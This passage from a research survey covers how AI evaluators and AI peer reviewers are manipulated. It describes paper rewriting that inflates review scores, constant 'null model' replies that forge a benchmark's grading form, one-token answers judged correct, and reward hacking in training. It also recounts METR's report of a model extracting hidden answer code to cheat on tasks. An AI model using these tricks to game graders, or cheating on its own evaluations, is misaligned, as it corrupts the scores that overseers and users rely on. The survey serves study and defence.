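Abstracts optimised against one model also raised ratings from other models, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and when the review instructions were more or less detailed. They succeeded less often in these tests, but when they did, ratings rose about as much as in the original setup. An author could therefore use this method without knowing which model a conference uses.

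Rewriting worked less often on the journal papers. The strongest kind of rewrite succeeded on four papers (20%) with Gemini 3 Flash and on one (5%) with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is no more than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that length explains this, because the abstract was only about 1.5% of a journal paper. The journal also had different review criteria.

The paper claims that inflated AI reviews could move some editors from rejection towards acceptance. The eight ratings were also closer together after rewriting, which might make an editor trust them more. Both effects are plausible, but they remain conjecture because the researchers ran no experiment with editors.

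### Repackaging a whole paper

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) used an editing system that could rewrite a paper's abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, but could not add scientific claims that the original paper didn't support. It could also rephrase the description of the methods and the analysis of results as long as the facts stayed the same. It could not change experimental data, tables of results, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

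The researchers used more than 500 unpublished machine-learning preprints with middling review scores. The editing system read the AI reviewer's comments and revised the paper, repeating this for up to eight rounds. Each version received three reviews under the official ICLR guidelines, and an attack counted as successful if the average score rose by at least 1 point out of 10.

| AI reviewer | Average before | Average after | Papers that gained at least 1 point |
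|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |

Across the three models, 75.1% of attacks succeeded and the mean gain was 1.21 points. This effect is much larger than the abstract-only figures above, since the mean includes failed attacks and those figures cover only successes. Scores varied too little between repeated reviews of the same paper to explain the gain (standard deviation 0.10 to 0.28 points).

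The two studies' results are more consistent than their headline numbers suggest. On a subset of papers, Yang, Sha and colleagues also tested an existing attack that edits only the abstract. It raised scores by an average of 0.46 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.27 with Sonnet 4.5, close to the rough averages implied by the Oxford results. Most of the extra gain in their main experiment seems to come from being able to edit the rest of the paper.

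Papers edited to suit one AI reviewer gained 1.42 points on average from that reviewer and 0.88 from the other two models. The smallest gain was only 0.13 points, from Sonnet 4.5 on papers edited for GPT-5-mini. The edits also raised the scores Sonnet 4.5 gave under the guidelines of two other conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, by 0.60 and 0.53 points on 6-point scales.

A human check raises some doubt about whether the edits changed only the presentation. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and edited papers without knowing which was which, and rated how well five aspects of the science matched. By the researchers' threshold, only 20 of the 30 pairs had the same content. Experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2, but conclusions and main claims scored 0.97, so the edited papers often made different claims from the same experiments. The higher scores are still troubling, because a careful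 reviewer might well lower the soundness score of a paper that makes bolder claims from unchanged evidence. But they show a failure to check claims against evidence as well as a response to style.

### Praise, criticism and the appearance of an answer

Yang's group compared the text of the reviews before and after each round of edits. Reviews became more positive about the paper's strengths in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. In 18.4% of rounds, the reviewer gave both more praise and harsher criticism. Criticism also became harsher in 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score, so new praise can outweigh new objections in the overall score.

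An AI evaluator produced these comparisons, so they could be flawed. When the researchers tested it on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, its judgments matched the direction of the ratings in 85% to 97% of cases, and swapping the order of the reviews almost never changed its answer. However, the evaluator was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under attack, and it may share that model's preferences.

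The study also found that an AI reviewer can mistake the discussion of a limitation for a solution to it. One paper proposed a quality measure for dimensionality reduction, which compresses data into fewer variables, and tested it on two datasets. The AI reviewer first gave the paper 3 out of 10, saying that two datasets were too few for a leading conference. The edited paper described the same two datasets as "complementary data regimes". In the next review, the AI reviewer listed this as a strength, softened its criticism and raised the score to 6.

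The first review listed six weaknesses. After the edits, three disappeared and three became milder, though the researchers say the paper had resolved none of them. One of their examples is doubtful. The first review criticised the paper for not analysing computational cost, and the edits added that analysis to the discussion, which looks like a partial fix. The other examples are more convincing. In one, the paper explained why a missing comparison would be impractical, and the second review treated the gap as less serious even though nobody had run the comparison.

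A likely reason is that the paper contains judgements of its own merit, and repeating them takes the reviewer less work than testing them against the results section. For example, the review repeated the paper's claim to be the first to fill a gap. This explanation is only a conjecture, and one hand-picked paper can't show how often reviewers do this.

The reviewers remained somewhat sensitive to missing evidence. For papers with concrete gaps, such as tests on a single dataset, scores rose but levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, just short of acceptance.

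### Length, formatting and tone

Editing a whole paper changes many features at once, so it can't show which one moved the score. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that differed in only one feature. To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the Markdown version minus the share for the plain one. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. If a model never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means it picks Markdown 88% of the time.

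Length had a less consistent effect. When one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts, Llama (+0.44), Gemini Pro (+0.40) and Gemini Flash (+0.24) favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). When the longer answer was more complete, all five models chose it at least 88% of the time.

Evaluators can also favour an answer because it looks informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models comparing answers to questions about images were over 65% accurate on data in which the more informative-looking answer was wrong 32% of the time. When the researchers balanced the data so that this answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. An evaluator that ignored the image and always chose the more informative-looking answer would score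 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data, close to the models' results. A dishonest submitter would make wrong answers look more informative as often as possible.

The best available figure on confident tone comes from the repackaging study. Editing rounds that removed self-deprecating language from a paper produced a new best version 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% for all rounds. The editing system often made several kinds of edit in the same round, so the change in tone may not explain the whole difference.

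In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), Yang, Hooi and colleagues automatically combined stylistic edits to answers. The edits raised scores in more than 65% of cases, counting any increase, with gains of 1 to 2 points on a 9-point scale. The researchers report that the edits did not change the answers' meaning. Evaluators had different weaknesses, and edits that worked on one did not readily work on another. The peer-review studies found more transfer between models, perhaps because their edits changed how a paper presented its contribution as well as its style.

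### Authority, order and the model's own style

A citation can make a claim look better supported even if the source doesn't exist. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. Both kinds of citation increased the models' rate of false statements. The rate rose most, by 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference. The models were not grading submissions, so this is indirect evidence about AI evaluators. An agent that looks up each citation could catch the fabricated ones, but it would need to read the sources more closely to catch real citations that don't support the claim.

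Labels that identify who wrote a text have a more direct effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to pairs of texts and swapped them. Evaluators most favoured text labelled as an expert's, followed by text labelled as a human's, as a language model's, and as of unknown origin. Swapping the human and language-model labels shifted Gemini's verdicts by 22% on one of the two datasets. None of the evaluators' explanations mentioned the labels. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead, so an operator could not detect the bias by reading them.

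The evidence on order is less settled. Soumik found almost no preference for the first answer shown, with scores of 0.04 or less for all five models. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that, on one dataset of long texts, GPT-5.2 changed its preferred text when the order was reversed for 55.6% of pairs. Soumik's models compared two identical answers and could call a tie, while GPT-5.2 had to compare two different long texts, and position can matter more when such a choice is close. Submitters rarely control the order, so for them this bias is usually random error. They can exploit it if an operator always shows items in a predictable order, such as by time of submission.

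An answer's position or length can sway even an evaluator that has the information to judge correctly. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight evaluators and found that a model's internal activations can still contain the right answer when its verdict is wrong. In 41 of the models, they edited the activations during a run to see whether the verdict changed, and located the pathways that carry position and length bias. On two tasks where the evaluator scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage.

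Self-preference, an evaluator's tendency to favour text from its own model family, is hard to measure because one model's text may simply be better than another's. Soumik found no uniform pattern in a comparison of Gemini and Claude answers. Yang's group suggests that self-preference could help explain why repackaged papers gained 1.42 points when the same model edited and reviewed them, compared with 0.88 otherwise. But the editing system had also used that reviewer's feedback, which would give it an advantage even without self-preference. The 0.54-point gap is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect in that study.

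### Statements about the consequences of the verdict

Some influences come from the text around the submission. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a study for the machine-learning conference ICML, tested whether telling an evaluator the consequences of its verdict changes that verdict. Three open-weight models labelled 1,520 chatbot responses, ranging from clearly safe to openly harmful, as safe or unsafe. Their instructions either did not mention consequences or included one of three statements: that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The four conditions produced 18,240 judgements in total.

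Evaluators became slightly more lenient. Averaged over the two safety benchmarks, the share of responses they labelled unsafe fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the evaluator and the statement it had read. The largest single drop was 9.8 points, from 33.1% to 23.3%, when a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 judged subtly harmful responses after reading that high scorers would reach millions of users. The researchers had expected that statement to make evaluators stricter.

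The 9.8-point figure comes from the most extreme of many comparisons, each on about 150 responses, so it probably overstates the effect. The study's count of 58 lenient comparisons out of 72 includes those in which nothing changed. The evaluators also weren't always more lenient: on a third benchmark of general questions, DeepSeek-V3 labelled more refusals unsafe after reading about consequences. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because it reduced false rejections of safe responses. The small average shift is more credible than the peak, although nobody has tested for it in proprietary frontier models.

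DeepSeek-R1 wrote 4,560 passages of reasoning after reading about the consequences, and a keyword search found no mention of them in any passage. The model could have referred to them in words the search didn't cover, but the result is consistent with *The Silent Judge*, which also found no mention of labels.

Submitters usually can't write the operator's instructions, so this is mainly a hazard for the operator. But an advertiser could write on its own page that rejection would put a small firm out of business. Gupta's group didn't test statements inside the submission.

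An operator's ordinary choices can shift leniency much more than this. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 evaluator designs with accuracies between 92.7% and 98.3%. Changing the model moved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points on average but leniency by 23.2 points. More detailed prompts made evaluators stricter. An operator who swaps models and checks only accuracy could therefore unknowingly make the review much easier to pass.

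### Does clearer writing deserve a higher score?

Review forms commonly ask for a rating of presentation, and a paper that readers can follow is more useful than one they can't. A better abstract might also correct the AI reviewer's misunderstanding of the paper. If the original abstract undersold sound work, the first score was too low and the second is more accurate. A violation of the merit-invariance condition shows that f responds to something besides merit, but not which of the two scores was right.

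This objection applies to the Oxford study more than the researchers acknowledge. Their most successful kind of rewrite aimed to make the abstract clearer and more precise while staying faithful to the paper, as a good editor would. They reply that the new abstracts were no more fluent than the originals, and that the most successful kind was slightly less fluent. But they measured fluency by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, and predictable text isn't necessarily clear.

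The evidence on the separate scores is stronger. A clearer abstract can earn a better presentation score, and perhaps help a reviewer see why the work matters, but it doesn't add a control group or fix a statistical error. An evaluator that had read the whole paper would therefore have little reason to raise the soundness score the most, or nearly the most.

The repackaging study weakens the objection. Local polishing of the prose produced a new best version in 27.8% of the rounds that used it, slightly below the 30.8% for all rounds, while repositioning the paper against earlier work did so in 49.3%. If clarity were driving the scores, polishing should have done better. Clearer writing also cannot make a test on two datasets any broader. Still, an editing system that revised papers over the same number of rounds with no adversarial aim gained 0.90 points with Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53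 for the full attack. An author who only wanted to respond to the reviewer's comments could thus have obtained more than half of the inflation. Yang's group concedes that clarification and manipulation cannot be cleanly separated, because the same sentence can be fair in one paper and misleading in another.

Neither team had human experts score both versions, though doing so would largely settle the matter. If the experts' scores rose as much as the AI reviewer's, the gains would look deserved, or at least no worse than the status quo.

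People also respond to presentation, so the fair comparison for a model is a human reviewer. In the only direct comparison here, two people judged 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from no preference in such a small sample. On the same pairs, four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. This suggests that formatting sways many models more than it sways people, but it is weak evidence about how experts read a scientific paper.

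An AI reviewer would be an easier target than a human one even if both were equally easy to sway. An author can't ask a human reviewer to rate twenty drafts of an abstract, but Li, Zhang and colleagues optimised an abstract against an AI reviewer in about five minutes for about a dollar. Human reviewers also differ in taste, so wording that pleases one may irritate another. If a conference gives every paper to the same model, wording that suits the model helps every author who finds it.

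## Empty answers that pass, and optimising for the grader

A paper with a reworded abstract is still a real paper, so it might deserve some of its extra score. But a submission with no merit, such as an answer that ignores the question, deserves no credit. Researchers have found evaluators that give such submissions a lot of credit.

### Constant replies on chatbot benchmarks

Developers often compare chatbots on automatic benchmarks, where an AI evaluator grades each chatbot's replies to a fixed set of requests. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered three such benchmarks with a "null model", which returns the same text for every request. The evaluator was a version of GPT-4 from November 2023.

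| Benchmark | Score | Null model | Best verified model, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | wins against a reference model, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | wins against a reference model | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | average rating out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The constant reply imitated the layout of the evaluator's own grading form, so the evaluator lost track of which request and which replies it was comparing. A handwritten version had a 76.8% win rate on AlpacaEval, and an automated search improved it further. Constant replies containing only self-praise or a request for a good grade won less than 1% of the time, so GPT-4 could recognise an empty answer when it read the text as an answer and not as part of the grading form. The attack is therefore a kind of prompt injection, like those that forge the end of a grading task, and its success is weak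 evidence that evaluators can't tell empty answers from full ones.

AlpacaEval's correction for length, added because evaluators tended to favour long replies, made the cheating more effective. The null model's reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Zheng and colleagues point out that a high rank is good publicity for a new model, which creates a motive for such cheating. The GPT-4 version they fooled is now very old. Newer evaluators resisted the plain notes in Subramanian's tests, but those tests didn't include a forged grading form.

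### Trivial answers marked correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a simpler failure by accident. They were training a small model to answer questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the evaluator, which compared each answer with a reference answer and returned yes or no. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. When the researchers gave the finished model 5,000 new questions, 94% of its replies were the same stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The evaluator marked about 90% of all the replies correct.

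The researchers then tested a range of evaluators with ten trivial inputs: a blank space, single punctuation marks, and short phrases in four languages that announce a solution. The questions came from five collections, from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and general reasoning. The evaluators had the reference answer each time, and every approval was false because none of the inputs contained an answer.

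| Evaluator | Average false approval rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case is the single most successful combination of input and question collection, which is the figure that matters against a deliberate cheat.

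Master-RM-7B, in the last row, is the researchers' fix. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, which usually contained no real work, and labelled these sentences as incorrect answers. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter evaluator on them and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. It agreed with human graders at κ = 0.90, so it wasn't resisting empty answers merely by rejecting everything.

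Most of the average improvement came from training on ordinary answers, and the 20,000 special examples removed most of the remaining errors. The base model averaged 12.6%, while an evaluator built from it and trained on the ordinary answers alone averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. Training a model to grade doesn't guarantee a low error rate, though. Another specialised evaluator, General-Verifier, had a worst case of 87%.

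Asking the evaluator to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts was not a reliable fix, and voting doesn't help when the evaluator approves a blank space every time. The combination reduced Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Evaluators that do the work themselves

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4, when grading, sometimes ignored its instructions and solved the question itself. It then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of the submitted one. If those two match, the evaluator approves even a submission that is only a punctuation mark.

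The researchers suspect that large models more often try to solve the question themselves. In the Qwen2.5 family, false approvals were low at 7 and 14 billion parameters and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the evaluator saw only the submission and the reference answer and had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false approval rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder mathematics set. On one set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

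So the explanation fits the mathematics much better than the general reasoning. It also implies that an evaluator should approve fewer trivial answers to hard questions, since it can't match the reference answer with a solution it fails to find. GPT-4o approved 21.5% of trivial answers to school arithmetic problems and 3.6% of those to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. But Llama 3 70B approved 89.1% of trivial answers to the AIME problems, most of which it almost certainly couldn't solve, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved a higher share on the AIME than on arithmetic. Self-solving is probably one cause among several, and the researchers offer it as a hypothesis.

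Removing the question is practical when a short reference answer exists. An evaluator of essays or advertisements has no reference answer, so without the criteria it would have nothing to judge by.

### The best of a hundred

Even an evaluator's ordinary errors are enough to cause trouble if somebody picks the highest score from a large pool. Suppose each submission's score is its merit plus an error, and that merit and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores is on average about 3.5.

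How much of that is merit? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula. With both averages at zero, the expected merit m of a submission that scored v is

E[m | v] = v × Var(m) / (Var(m) + Var(error)).

The two variances are equal here, so merit accounts for half of the winner's score, about 1.8, and error for the other half. The winner is better than average, but by only about half as much as it appears.

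Error makes up more of the top score when the submissions are close in quality. If the standard deviation of merit is 0.5 instead of 1, the top score among 100 submissions is about 2.8, and only a fifth of that, less than 0.6, is merit. If one advertiser writes 100 versions of the same page and changes only the presentation, merit doesn't vary, so the top version scores about 2.5 above the average version, all of it error.

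Grading the winning version again removes the part of that gain due to chance, but not any part due to the grader's consistent bias towards that version's wording.

### Training against an evaluator

Unlike picking the best of 100 answers, training changes the model that writes them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, an evaluator gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The evaluator's score is the only measure of merit in the process, so training reinforces any error that raises it, which researchers call reward hacking.

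Gao and colleagues measured what happens as a model is optimised for its grader. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model (a model trained to output a score) instead and called it the "gold" model. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against these imitations, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the imitation's score kept rising, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

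They expressed the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

and for picking the best of n answers it followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α sets the initial gain and β the strength of the later damage. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the second formula peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and is gone by d = 4. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a demanding test for a curve chosen by trial and error.

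The merit-plus-error example can't produce the fall, because in that example a higher score always means higher expected merit. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the evaluator grading answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the evaluator learns to reward length, and the model then writes answers so long that the extra length no longer makes them better. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the damage came more slowly. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation but didn't over-optimise more.

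The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment does not measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the evaluator, which theirs could not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, although it used GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth. It is less settled how the amount of preference data affects the results, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for this.

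### Experiments with written rubrics

Many developers now use a language model with a written rubric as the evaluator in training. The rubric lists criteria for each question, the evaluator decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Splitting quality into small yes-or-no judgements ought to leave less room for error.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak evaluator (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had a panel of three frontier models check the evaluator's verdicts. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria the training evaluator had newly credited and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

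With the weak evaluator, the wrongly credited share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones, so by the end most of the model's apparent learning was unearned credit. With the stronger evaluator, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. These figures are probably underestimates, because a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three panel members rejected it.

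On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger evaluator was still improving. The weak evaluator's own scores did not show this decline, and were at or near their highest when training ended.

The evaluators made mundane mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, crediting a claim that the answer only implied, or accepting something on roughly the right topic. The weak evaluator made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Training made the errors that were there at the start more frequent, but didn't lead the model to an exotic trick.

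A better evaluator can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. Even when the model was trained with the stronger evaluator, judges using the rubric preferred its answers, while judges giving an overall opinion without the rubric preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Those judges were also language models, so their opinion isn't final, but a rubric that mostly checks whether things are present encourages answers that mention everything.

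In most training runs nobody knows which biases the evaluator has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added one. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tried each bias on two sets of tasks, and the model found and exploited it in six of the eight runs.

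The time this took varied from 68 training steps to 478. On the instruction-following tasks, the model exploited the favoured words by step 116, the format by step 301 and self-praise only by step 478. The researchers think features that were already common in good answers spread early because training rewarded them along with the good work, while self-praise spread late because it was more common in bad answers. With only six successful runs, the evidence for this is suggestive at best. If the explanation is right, the biases a model exploits first are also the hardest to notice, because they resemble signs of a good answer.

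Self-praise did the most damage once the model found it. On HealthBench, the self-praising model scored 36.1, below both the untrained model (42.8) and the model trained without a planted bias (47.4). Yet among the models trained on instruction-following, the self-praising one scored higher on Arena-Hard than the one trained without a planted bias, 10.5 to 8.5. A language model also grades Arena-Hard, and the researchers suspect that it gives higher scores to the same habits. A developer who checks one AI evaluator with another may therefore miss the problem.

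Self-praise can also appear without researchers inserting it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), trained models included claims in their answers that the answers were correct, and the evaluator gave them credit for it. When the researchers had the answers regraded with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text, the average rubric score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter instructions can also lower deserved scores, so inflation may not account for the whole drop. For 41.2% of questions in the same training run, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric could no longer separate good answers from bad ones on those questions.

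Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the target the model optimises for keeps changing. Hiding 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Cheats, markets and training runs

Zheng and colleagues' null model simulates a person who intends to cheat, studies the evaluator, and writes something that would make no sense to a human reader. Rules and penalties can deter such people, and their odd submissions can expose them.

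A market can produce similar results without anyone cheating. Suppose 500 companies sell supplements and revise their landing pages for ordinary reasons. The evaluator approves some pages and rejects others, and the sellers whose pages failed copy the wording of those that passed. After a few rounds, most of the pages share whatever the evaluator favours, though possibly no seller knows what that is. This is the best-of-100 example spread over many people, and companies that write web content for AI search are in a similar position. There is nobody obvious to punish, because imitating a successful competitor is normal business.

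A training run involves no intent. The model that answered every question with a stock phrase did so because the algorithm reinforced what scored well. Threatening penalties is useless here, but the developer controls the run and can stop it, change the reward or use a better evaluator. Training can also search for high-scoring answers much more thoroughly than a person would, because one run can include many thousands of scored attempts.

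An author could submit a manipulated paper in good faith. They might ask a chatbot to improve the paper, and the chatbot may have learned in training to write what AI evaluators reward.

### When the scoring of cheating decides the result

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its "time horizon". It defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, whether or not the model intends to cheat. For instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with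 the same standard software.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the model behaved the same way in all three rows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model.

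None of the rules measures the model's real ability. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate what it can do. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

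## Scientific peer review

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, it asks other researchers to judge whether the work is sound and important. Careers depend on these judgements, and the largest AI conferences struggle to find enough experienced reviewers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to assess them.

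### Official uses of AI

AAAI responded by adding an AI reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. It read each paper as both a PDF and converted text, and looked in turn for faults in the story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewers.

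The AI review gave no score that an author could inflate, but the senior committee members who chose which papers advanced could read it. Among the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. An author who swayed the AI review could therefore have swayed a few of the reviewers and committee members. Some respondents worried that authors would write for the AI's preferences instead of for scientific quality, and the rewriting experiments described earlier suggest that authors could do so.

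The team also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system caught 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for reviews generated from a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, catching 44.8%, and the most common complaint in the survey's written comments was poor judgement of novelty and significance. The system may therefore be least able to check claims that overstate a paper's contribution. The planted errors included no text meant to mislead the system, so the test doesn't measure resistance to manipulation.

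Other conferences gave AI a smaller role. ICLR gave its 2025 reviewers AI feedback on reviews they had already written, so a submission could influence the tool only indirectly. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an experimental assistant that reviewers of computational linguistics papers could try from March 2026. NeurIPS designed a trial that randomly assigns each of a volunteer reviewer's papers to one of three conditions: no AI, an open-ended chat with a model, or a more guided chat. Authors must also consent, and the organisers log every exchange.

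ICML let its 2026 reviewers state a preference between two policies, and let authors insist on the stricter one. Policy A prohibits the use of language models. Policy B lets a reviewer upload the paper to a model that meets privacy conditions and ask what a passage means, but not ask for a summary or for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. In principle, Policy B leaves the judgement to the human reviewer, but an instruction hidden in the file could still bias the model's explanation of a passage.

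Journal publishers also disagree about the use of AI in peer review. Springer Nature allows some use and Elsevier prohibits it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Venue | AI use allowed in review |
|---|---|
| AAAI 2026 | One official, labelled AI review per paper, without a score |
| ICML 2026, Policy A | None, apart from tools such as spelling checkers and web search |
| ICML 2026, Policy B | Help with understanding the paper, finding related work and polishing the review |
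| NeurIPS 2026 | Background research; submissions may go only to approved models |
| Springer Nature | Some assistance |
| Elsevier | None |

Authors get AI help too. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) describes a Google tool that gave authors feedback before the ICML deadline. NeurIPS offered the same tool, and neither conference showed the feedback to reviewers. This help is legitimate, but a paper revised using one AI's feedback may also score higher with an AI reviewer for reasons unrelated to its merit.

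### Reviewers who use AI without saying so

Many reviewers probably break these rules in private. Biswas and colleagues cite a *Nature* article reporting that more than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, examined 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

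Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but false alarms probably explain little of the 21%. When Pangram ran a similar test on reviews from 2022, before chatbots were widely available, it classed nearly all of them as human-written. A harder problem is that the detector can't distinguish a reviewer who let a chatbot judge the paper from one who read it carefully and had a chatbot write up the notes.

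These papers had about four reviews each. If the 21% is right and AI-written reviews fall on papers at random, the chance that a paper has at least one is 1 − 0.79⁴, or about 61%. The chance that a planted instruction reaches a model is lower, because some reviewers who use AI won't have uploaded the paper itself. Still, an author can add a hidden sentence with almost no effort and without knowing which reviewers use AI, and if every reviewer obeys the ban, the sentence has no effect.

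A ban may even make the manipulation more attractive. A reviewer who secretly uses a chatbot works without whatever safeguards an official system has, and without the logs that NeurIPS keeps in its trial. If the chatbot's verdict looks suspiciously positive, the reviewer can't easily report it without admitting to the upload. The editor then receives the verdict under a human name, with a score, and gives it the weight of a human judgement. AAAI's labelled review offered a manipulator none of these advantages.

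### The discoveries of July 2025

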